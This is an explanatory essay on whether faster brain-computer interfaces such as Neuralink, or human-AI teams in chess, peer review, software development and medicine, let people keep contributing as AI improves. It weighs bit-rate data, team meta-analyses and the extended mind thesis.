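Before Neuralink's trials, academic groups had reached only a few bits per second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* cites a 2017 Stanford study in which three participants scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7. Noland Arbaugh, who received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024, scored 4.6 in his first research session. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) describes how some of the implant's threads then pulled out of his brain and his score fell sharply, but he later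 reached 8.0 after the company's engineers rewrote the software. The engineers scored about 10 with a mouse.

By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the company put able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second and said a participant called Nick had passed 10 within his first week. In October Neuralink announced a new record of 11.32, up from an earlier best of 10.39, and claimed that this beat most able-bodied people, though the best of them still score higher. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the top score at Neuralink as 17.1 on a 35 by 35 grid, which must belong to someone without an implant because it is well above the participants' record.

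Progress in speech may matter more to patients. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that one participant produced 75 English words a minute in the first week of use, with an error rate of 5.8%. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, about the pace of conversation. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another group's implant, with which a participant typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of them wrong. A user might prefer either implant, depending on how much trouble a mistake causes.

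The cursor scores and participant numbers come from Neuralink's own posts, which are not peer-reviewed, and the records are individual participants' best results. The company's list of publications includes speech data in *Muscle & Nerve*, but Neuralink describes them as early data shared at a conference. The only later participant count, 26, is weaker still, because Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) takes it from a post on X in June. Better evidence should come from a pivotal trial, which regulators rely on when deciding whether to approve a device. By December 2026 Neuralink had permission to run one and was recruiting for it.

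The implant almost certainly helps some of the people who have it. Arbaugh used to control a tablet with a stick held in his mouth, which a carer had to put in place. He could use it only while sitting upright, and it kept him from talking normally. With the implant he could play games and browse the internet from his bed, and in one week he used it for 69 hours. The man with the PlayStation controller said that with his own mouth stick he had been "like a bird just pecking at an iPad". UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* (2025) reports that a man with motor neurone disease was moving a cursor the day after his operation.

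The case for giving implants to healthy people is much less developed. Musk says it makes sense to start with patients, because the operation will always carry some risk and they have the most to gain. He would consider augmenting healthy people once thousands had used the device for years with minimal risk. He also wants to give patients faster communication than anyone else has, and on Webgrid the record holder already outscores the average mouse user. But a healthy person who had brain surgery to go from 10 to 11.32 bits per second would gain about eight clicks a minute.

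In 2024 Musk thought the rate might reach a megabit per second within perhaps five years. That is about 88,000 times the October record, which is about 40% higher than the 8.0 bits per second Arbaugh reached two and a half years earlier. On 30 October 2026 Musk said the implant's output would far exceed the fastest human speech and typing within a few years, but he gave no figure.

### Why 200 bits per second is not human output

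Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, says its Connexus implant transfers information at over 200 bits per second, and that this is more than 20 times faster than the first results Neuralink reported. The company makes both claims in *Think Fast*, a summary of its own preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed.

The two companies are measuring different things. Paradromics' *Preclinical Neural Signal Stability* explains that the company has done its functional testing in the hearing part of the brain in sheep. In this kind of test, researchers play chosen sounds and work out how well the recordings reveal which sound the animal heard. The result measures how much information the electrodes and software can carry out of the brain when the sheep doesn't have to communicate or decide anything.

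Higher capacity could still be very useful. A clearer recording leaves less ambiguity for the decoder to resolve, so a patient might be able to speak faster or with fewer errors. But capacity is only an upper limit on what a person could send through the device, and raising it does not give the person more to send.

### Whether people have more to send

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people produce only about 10 bits per second however they express themselves. Their first example is an expert typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, compared with 5 bits or more if every key were equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on that predictability and slow down drastically when typing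 random letters.

To test whether finger speed limits the rate, Zheng and Meister look for tasks in which people take in information without having to act on it at once, so that their hands don't slow them down. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so recognising one takes 65 bits. A champion who solved the cube blindfolded first studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. The order of a shuffled deck of cards contains about 226 bits, and a record holder memorised a deck in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

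| Activity | Bits per second, according to Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, measured in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects, over half a second | 30–50 |

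The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times as much as a person uses. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, so an implant that recorded a few dozen neurons carrying different information could exceed Paradromics's 200 bits per second without the person thinking any faster.

Zheng and Meister connect the low rate to the fact that people seem to think about one thing at a time. A guest at a party can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Nobody yet knows why the brain works this way when it processes sights and sounds in parallel.

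Zheng and Meister call the belief that people have far more to say than they can express "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could have any of about a thousand different thoughts in the next second. It may feel as if all of them are already in mind, but only one will occur. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could do just as well with a telephone.

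By Zheng and Meister's method, Neuralink's speech participant produced about 6 bits per second at 75 words a minute, and the target of 140 words a minute would be about 12. Tesla Mag also reports that participants typed at up to 40 words a minute by matching letters to imagined finger movements, which is about 3 bits per second. That is well below the cursor scores, perhaps partly because Webgrid assigns random targets, while language is predictable. Patients have plenty to gain before they reach the speed of ordinary speech. If Zheng and Meister are right, improvements beyond that point will matter much less.

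Social Capital, an investment firm, treats the same figures as a reason to build implants. It likens a person to someone with fibre-optic internet who can reply only through a 1990s dial-up modem. The comparison would support an upgrade if people had long replies ready to send, but the cube and card results suggest that they don't.

### Disputes over the number

In a 2025 reply called *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister leave out the continuous control of the body. Someone who walks over rough ground or recovers from a stumble uses a great deal of information, very little of which becomes a deliberate choice.

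Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. In their example, scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a world where most edges ran within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to learning roughly 2 bits. This may be a good answer to someone who thinks the brain secretly stores everything it sees, but it doesn't show how much information a kitten uses to land on its feet.

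"About 10" is also a loose figure, since several entries in the table are three or four times higher. Speech is 39 bits per second in one measurement but 13 in Zheng and Meister's own calculation from a comfortable speaking rate, probably because the calculation allows more for what listeners can predict. All the tasks use ordinary senses and muscles, so the results don't rule out that a brain would learn to do more with a new kind of channel, especially if someone grew up with it.

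These objections could matter for some uses of an implant, such as steering a robot body, where a person might benefit from sending the detailed signals that normally control limbs instead of a few spoken orders. They support Musk's broader argument much less, because an AI doesn't need the signals that keep someone upright to learn what they think. Even at 50 bits per second, a person would be 20 billion times slower than the terabit machine Musk imagines. At a megabit per second they would still be a million times slower, so if the difference in speed is what makes people irrelevant, the connection Musk forecasts would not prevent it.

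Zheng and Meister expect machines to leave people behind anyway. Today's roads and junctions suit drivers who process 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister suggest that once the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that think hundreds of times faster. People would then have to keep off them, as snails should today. Their paper therefore supports the worry that humans will become marginal, but it casts doubt on Musk's proposed solution.

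### Bostrom's objection and the rest of the brain

Nick Bostrom criticised interfaces of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014), two years before Neuralink was founded. He accepted that implants could help patients, but thought healthy people could get most of the same benefits from screens, keyboards and voices, without risking infection or bleeding in the brain. He also doubted that brains could easily exchange thoughts directly, because each brain develops its own way of representing concepts and lacks the common formats that let computers share files.

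His main point is that delivering data to the brain faster would do little for understanding unless the parts that interpret the data improved as well. The eyes already supply millions of bits per second, and much of the brain is used to make sense of them. Because the parts that interpret data make up most of the brain, a device that could do their work would itself be an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can handle the full range of human mental tasks), and it would not need to be implanted in anyone's head.

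This is a more basic problem for Musk than the exact number of bits. It would remain even if people were ten times faster than Zheng and Meister estimated, because a person has to understand what an AI tells them before they can add anything to it. The N1 also carries signals only out of the brain. Neuralink is developing a device, Blindsight, that would stimulate the visual cortex so that blind people could see, but by late October 2026 the company had not announced a date for a human trial. Even if Blindsight works well, it would give its users another way to see, and sighted people can already read an AI's answers on a screen.

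A defender of Musk can reply that speed changes how people work. Someone who gets answers instantly may try more ideas and drop bad ones sooner, so a faster link might also improve their thinking. This seems plausible, and many people have experienced it with search engines. How much it helps depends on how much of the work is communication.

In an example with invented numbers, someone working with an AI spends 60 minutes on a task, with 45 minutes spent thinking, 10 typing requests and reading replies, and 5 waiting for the AI. A perfect link would eliminate the 10 minutes of communication, but the task would still take 50 minutes. The actual saving might be smaller, because people do some of their thinking while they type and read.

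| | Thinking | Communicating | AI working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and screen | 45 min | 10 min | 5 min | 60 min |
| Perfect link | 45 min | 0 min | 5 min | 50 min |
| AI does most of the thinking, with keyboard and screen | 5 min | 10 min | 5 min | 20 min |
| AI does most of the thinking, with a perfect link | 5 min | 0 min | 5 min | 10 min |

The last two rows are the strongest case for Musk's argument. Suppose the AI improves until the person only needs 5 minutes to decide what they want, and assume the AI still needs 5 minutes for its share. The link now halves the total time, from 20 minutes to 10. So Musk may well be right that communication will become a more serious bottleneck as AI gets better. But the link is more valuable here because the person is doing less of the work, and leaving the person out would halve the time again. People would stay in the process only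 if their 5 minutes made the result better or someone insisted on keeping them.

### Thinking a request to Grok

In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant with ALS, a disease that had taken away his ability to move and speak. They built several new features with him. One recognises when he is trying to speak, so he no longer needs a button to start and stop recording. Another sends his synthesised voice straight into phone calls, and he used it to joke with his wife.

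They also connected his implant to an AI agent, a program that can carry out a multi-step task by itself. The participant thinks "Hey Neuralink" and then a request, and the agent operates the computer to carry it out. The agent runs on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. So far, only one person has tried the prototype. Tesla Mag notes that Neuralink's post contained no figures for speed or accuracy.

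The agent could be a great help to this ALS patient. Booking a taxi with a cursor takes dozens of movements, and the decoder can misread any of them. With an agent, he only has to make himself understood once. Zheng and Meister had recommended a similar machine for paralysed people in general, one that predicts what its user wants so that a few words are enough. They thought most of those people could simply speak to it, without surgery, but the ALS patient cannot. Arbaugh can speak, and he still found that an implant let him do things a voice command might not, such as play fast games with his friends.

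The agent may show how much people can do with a slow link, although Neuralink presents it as a first glimpse of what a faster one could make possible. By Zheng and Meister's method, a ten-word request contains about 50 bits, and at 75 words a minute it takes 8 seconds. A link ten times faster would save about 7 seconds on a job that could take the agent several minutes.

The participant contributes the wish to have something done, much as Musk suggested when he called humans a source of will. If he asks for dinner for two on Friday, Grok may choose the restaurant, the time and the table. A faster link would make it less tiring to specify these himself and easier to step in when Grok made a mistake. He would still have to think about what he wanted and read what Grok had done, and the implant speeds up neither. His wife could make the same ten-word request aloud in about four seconds and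 contribute just as much to the result.

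## Chess teams, and what the human still adds

Neuralink's participant can ask for a dinner reservation and let Grok choose the restaurant. Most people hope to add more than that when they work with an AI, for instance by catching its mistakes or thinking further ahead. Whether they can depends on how good the AI is. Chess has the longest record of what happens as AI improves, because people have competed since 1998 in human–AI teams, in which a person and an AI system produce one joint answer. Since then, chess engines, the programs that choose moves, have gone from about as good as the best humans to far better, while the rules have stayed the same.

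### Advanced and freestyle chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov then proposed "advanced chess", in which both players consult an engine but choose their own moves. Vinge had imagined something similar in a 1984 novel. Kasparov tried advanced chess in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. They tied a six-game match 3–3, with an hour each per game. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without engines. He thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The engines probably improved both players' moves, but also made the difference in skill between them matter less.

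In 2005 the chess server Playchess hosted a freestyle tournament, which people and computers could enter in any combination. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers at once won the tournament. Their skill at directing their engines to examine particular positions deeply outweighed their opponents' faster machines and better chess knowledge.

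Kasparov told the story in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (*The New York Review of Books*, February 2010). He concluded that a weak player who worked well with a machine could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who worked less well with a machine. The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in *Average Is Over* (2013). In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, spoke of "centaur warfighting", borrowing the chess players' name for a human–computer team.

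One surprising result was thin evidence for such a broad hope. Hydra won the next tournament in the same series, and people working with engines won the six tournaments after that. But by 2013 Cowen and others found it hard to see much advantage in adding a person to an engine. In 2017 the engine Zor won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human–computer team came third.

In 2017 Kasparov still said that a human-machine team with the right operator could outperform the best computers. He had no such hopes for people playing alone. *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, a review of his later book, quotes him calling the period when humans and machines could compete at chess "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". These views are consistent because a machine that beats every human may still make mistakes that a human can catch. The amateurs of 2005 depended on such mistakes,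 and engines have made fewer and fewer since.

### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Correspondence chess gives people an excellent chance to add something, because players can spend days on a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, allows engines. In 2005 the German correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel won two games and drew a third against Hydra, in a match that lasted many months.

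Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how people used to beat opponents who had engines. In one of his games he reached a position that a 2014 book had analysed. The book recommended castling, and engines of the time rated this highly because White came out a pawn ahead, although Black could then block the position and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and headed for a different endgame. He had worked out that it was winning, but the win was too many moves away for the engines to find.

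Gaining an advantage from this kind of planning has become much harder. Older engines searched enormous numbers of moves and scored the resulting positions using rules that programmers wrote. Newer ones score positions with neural networks, which learn from examples and judge long-term prospects better. Edwards used the newer engines to check his old games and found serious errors in almost all of them.

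In the world final, Edwards tried to outplan Sergey Osipov of Russia. He manoeuvred for 37 moves until Osipov advanced a particular pawn. The next stage of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. Edwards had to try something else, and the game still ended in a draw. He thinks slow manoeuvres like these may be the main hope humans have left. He became world champion with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error.

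A tally on Chess.com, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, lists 119 draws in the 136 games of the 32nd ICCF World Championship final, played from 2020 to 2022. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and the others drew 116 of the 120 games they played against each other. During the next final, a contributor to the November 2023 forum discussion *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* said he would not be surprised if there were only one win, caused by a player miscopying the engine's move.

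That final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025) explained in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all ten wins followed from the sudden death of one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov. The ten opponents who received those wins shared the title, and the six who had drawn with him finished behind them. By August 2026 the players in the next final had completed 54% of their games, and all of those were draws, according to Tani's next report (2026).

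Around 98% of games in many tournaments now end in draws, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025). Neural networks are only part of the reason. In *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, a 2021 discussion named after the type of network that engines had recently adopted, one contributor put the draw rate above 95% among the strongest players and said the problem was older than the networks. Another saw no upward trend among weaker players, some of whom apparently don't use engines.

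Draws also come partly from the game itself. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, who already held that a game ought to end in a draw if both sides play properly. Good play by anyone should therefore produce many draws, and these finals never compared a team with an engine playing alone. They do show that differences between the humans hardly affect the results any more. The finalists are very experienced and spend more than two years on the event. If a skilled operator could still improve much on an engine, the better operators should beat the worse ones, but they almost never do, so the players seem to have become marginal to the result.

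Chess may understate what a person can add to an AI, because no team can do better than perfect play. Research projects and businesses have no such limit, so a small improvement by a person could still make a difference.

Correspondence players have looked for rules that would produce more wins. Nickel organised a tournament, starting in November 2025, to test a scoring system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. Under his system, a player who draws with more material than the opponent gets three points, and the opponent gets one. In 2022, Kaan started a discussion with *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*. In that discussion, the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman favoured penalising players who repeat a position for the third time.

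Such rules could well make more games decisive, but programmers can adapt engines to them. A member of the same forum had already altered Stockfish, a leading engine, to avoid repetition. One of Nickel's readers thinks correspondence chess has become unnecessary, because an engine championship does the same job without people. Many players evidently disagree, since entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose by about 23% in 2026.

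### When overriding the AI helps

A person who checks an AI's answers improves them only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a person checks them all. If they override 10% of the right answers and correct 60% of the wrong ones, they introduce 95 errors and fix 30, which leaves 885 right answers.

- Right answers spoiled: 950 × 0.10 = 95
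- Wrong answers corrected: 50 × 0.60 = 30
- Team's score: 950 − 95 + 30 = 885

The AI alone would have scored 950. The person catches most of the AI's mistakes but lowers the score overall by also overriding some of its right answers, which are 19 times as common as its mistakes. If the person overrides the AI whenever they disagree with it, they would have scored the same 885 alone, so the team gains nothing from having the AI.

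To break even, the person can spoil at most 30 right answers out of 950, or about 3.2%. More generally, if *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the person overrides, the team beats the AI when

r < c × (1 − a) ÷ a

The limit shrinks quickly as the AI improves, even if the person goes on catching 60% of its mistakes.

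| AI's accuracy | Share of right answers the person can override before the team does worse than the AI |
|---|---|
| 70% | 25.7% |
| 90% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% |

A person who overrides 10% of an AI's right answers is a good partner for an AI that is right 70% of the time but, with the same habits and skill, a bad one for an AI that is right 95% of the time. In practice, the person would probably also catch a smaller share of the better AI's mistakes, because those tend to be harder to spot.

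The same person could still help if they checked fewer answers. Suppose the AI marks 100 cases as doubtful, including 40 of its 50 mistakes. If the person checks only those 100 cases, they correct 24 mistakes and change 6 right answers to wrong ones, so the team scores 968. This depends on the AI marking the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A pharmacist who misses a dangerous dose may kill somebody, which is far worse than wasting a few minutes querying a safe prescription. If missing an error is ten times as bad as overriding a right answer, the break-even rate rises from 3.2% to about 32%, and a person who overrides 10% of right answers is well worth having.

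### What experiments with teams have found

In 2024 the best summary of such experiments was Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, published that year. It pooled 370 comparisons from over 100 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI rather than chatbots. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples.

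On average, the teams scored 0.23 below whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (95% confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.39 below), though they scored 0.64 above humans working alone. Teams did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the human and worse when it was the AI, as one would expect from the override calculation.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) returned to the question with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the same researchers' earlier review. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 below the better of the human and the AI, or 0.20 below without eight experiments that had unusual results.

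Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this research can show whether AI helps people but not whether people help AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained most from AI in tasks where the AI was better than they were. When a worker's results improve greatly with an AI assistant, the worker may therefore have become the weaker member of the team.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the example in which the person checks only doubtful cases, but it is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The findings also have some unusual weaknesses. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed work, which takes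 time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models weaker than the best of late 2026.

People may still add a lot to the review of scientific papers, since a paper usually has more than one flaw. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Points raised only by AI reviewers were correct 81.8% of the time, but a panel of three AI reviewers matched only 46.3% of the specific criticisms from a human panel. AI reviewers also repeated one another much more than human reviewers did, with overlaps of 20.9% and 3.4% respectively. Adding a human to an AI panel may therefore help more than adding another AI, even if the human is no better at reviewing.

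The low match is weaker evidence that humans see things AI cannot, because human reviewers seldom make the same criticisms as each other. A second human panel might also have missed much of what the first found.

A survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), from a trial at the AI conference AAAI, gives a similar impression. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. These are opinions, some from people whose own papers were under review, and they don't show which reviews led to better decisions.

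### More code than people can read

Software companies provide a larger, messier test of people working with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

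By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as created by AI. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI raised the output of individual developers by 46%. They are confident about the direction of the effect but less so about its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

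The number of pull requests across the company tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that human reviewers looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment, so people had not become lazier. The amount of code grew while the human contribution stayed about the same size, much as the argument that people become marginal predicts.

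It is unclear what the company lost. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. The human comments may never have caught many serious mistakes, or they may have prevented problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The measures that He and colleagues used would miss such slow damage.

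They describe human attention and judgment as the new bottleneck. That gave the company a reason to send work around its people, which it did, even though being the bottleneck can sound like being important. The person's five minutes in the Neuralink example create the same incentive.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has also become the constraint at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go.

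In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating, which is a good reason for caution. Even if the share is accurate, it doesn't measure how often supervisors changed Claude's decisions or how often those changes were improvements. Without both figures, no one can work out whether the supervision makes the research better.

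### What people contribute besides corrections

Chess tests only some of what people can contribute, because its rules already set the goal. In a company, somebody has to decide which product to build, and being better at building products does not by itself reveal which one the owners want. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* describes a scenario of Anthropic's in which people keep control of the direction and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Those 100 people would matter a great deal, but the scenario is less reassuring for everybody else, whose wages and employment raise a separate problem.

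The people who set the AI's goals would also need to be able to check whether it was pursuing them, and they may lose the skills this takes if they rarely do the work themselves. If they can no longer judge the AI's work and rely on it to explain their options, they may have little real control.

People can also know things that an AI has no access to. A doctor may notice that a patient is too frightened to mention a symptom, and a developer may remember that one large customer depends on an odd feature. This advantage is more durable than the one Edwards had over older engines, because an AI cannot make up for missing information just by reasoning better. But it shrinks when people give the AI access to more of their conversations and records.

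Results from the software company may hint at this advantage. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Much of what matters about old code may exist only in the memories of the people who wrote it. But the older code also used older technology, which may explain the difference instead.

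Somebody may also have to answer for a decision. If a bridge collapses, a court can punish the engineer who approved the design, and the engineer knows this when deciding whether to sign, but a court cannot punish an AI. This is a fair reason to keep a person involved even when the AI is usually right, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse.

But a person can be answerable for work without influencing it much. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a human approval with no written comment. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. Others were probably too busy to look closely, but would still have had to explain themselves if the code had failed.

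## AI assistants as a merger without implants

Reviewers at the software company treated AI-written code as someone else's work, which they could accept or reject. People who consult an AI assistant all day may have a closer relationship with it. Altman thought in 2017 that phones had already begun the merger. A famous argument in philosophy gives him some support, because it implies that a tool can be part of someone's mind without being inside their head.

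### Otto's notebook

The argument comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Chalmers later argued for integration by elimination. The paper begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, but turning it on the screen with a button takes about a third of that time. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, before they have decided where to put it. If a brain implant did the turning instead, most people would count it as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

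Philosophers now call this reasoning the parity principle. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside.

In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, since he uses the notebook as she uses her memory.

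Clark and Chalmers reject the possible objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They argue that this explains his behaviour in a needlessly complicated way, and that it would be just as odd to say that Inga has beliefs only about what is in her memory.

Four features of the example make them confident about it:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
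- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are less sure that the last of these is necessary.

The list does not require a fast connection. In Clark and Chalmers' example, Inga's friend Lucy recalls the address slowly because the link between her memory and the rest of her brain is poor, but she still knows it. If they are right about Lucy, a person could merge with an AI through a keyboard, and Musk's faster link would be convenient but not necessary.

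Many people will doubt that relying on something makes it part of you. A diver relies constantly on her air tank, but the tank is not part of her body. Clark and Chalmers would probably answer that the tank does a different job from her lungs, while Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory. Philosophers still disagree about whether the notebook does.

### Whether a chatbot would count

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet could be part of most people's minds, but they made an exception for anyone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many people now fit that description, and anyone with a phone can consult a chatbot constantly and easily. Short interruptions in access don't matter much, since Otto, the man in their example who uses a notebook as his memory, also has to put it down when he showers.

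The comparison with a chatbot is weaker when it comes to trust. Otto can sensibly accept whatever he reads in his notebook, because he wrote it. A chatbot's answers are sometimes made up, so a careful user checks them, and the more they check, the less the chatbot resembles a part of their mind. The people who come closest to merging with a chatbot are therefore those who believe its answers without checking.

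A chatbot also generates answers that its user has never seen and so can't have accepted earlier. A person doesn't already know Portuguese tax law just because they could ask a chatbot to explain it. Stored appointments, notes and other information the user has given an assistant qualify much more easily as part of the user's mind, since they are an electronic version of Otto's notebook.

The parity principle is broader than the four conditions because it covers the process of thinking as well as stored beliefs. If somebody worked out a tax problem in their head, we would call it thinking, so a chatbot's work on the same problem might count as part of its user's thinking. But the user may have contributed little to it. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for such cases, which they place between creation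 that a person intends and steers from within, and thinking that extends into outside tools. For example, someone who accepts an AI's suggested sentence for an email may recognise it as what they wanted to say, even though they did not have it in mind.

Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, asks how ChatGPT and similar systems compare with a brain, a question nobody needed to ask about Otto's notebook in 1998. The question makes sense for a chatbot because it can produce new ideas as well as store old ones, which also makes it a poor match for the notebook.

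Only Otto writes in his notebook, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. Users may then get different answers to the same questions without knowing why. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a new entry if somebody tampered with the notebook, but they don't settle the question. New Scientist mentions a real experiment in which researchers secretly added a word to a typed list. A secretly added entry fails the condition that the owner must have accepted it earlier, however much the owner trusts it now.

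Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If a chatbot really were part of its users' minds, changing it would be more like surgery than a software update, and a company would need much better consent than a ticked box.

If an assistant counts as part of the person, then anyone with a superintelligent assistant would in a sense be superintelligent, and Chalmers's demanding kind of integration would require only a phone. This seems too easy. Otto wrote every entry in his notebook, while a chatbot's user may contribute only a question. Critics of merging worry that the biological part of the mind will contribute little, and counting the AI as part of the mind doesn't increase that contribution.

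Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, start from the same theory of extended thinking but warn that generative AI may make students less mentally active, because it is likely to replace thinking they would otherwise do themselves. Experiments would need to test whether this happens.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

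Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, for a mental task instead of doing it in one's head. New Scientist traces worries about its harms back at least to Socrates. Forgetting how to manage without a shopping list seldom does much damage. The worry is more serious when lives depend on a task that people sometimes still have to do without the aid.

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. In 2025, a team led by Krzysztof Budzyń compared colonoscopies that Polish endoscopists did without the software in the three months before their clinics introduced it with those they did without the software in the three months after.

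*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these unassisted procedures before AI arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point fall runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and a co-author told GI & Hepatology News that each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that most of them found fewer adenomas than before.

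It is much harder to say that AI caused the fall. Budzyń's team did not assign doctors or clinics to AI at random, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Allan Tucker, another professor of AI, notes that the endoscopy department went through major changes midway through the study.

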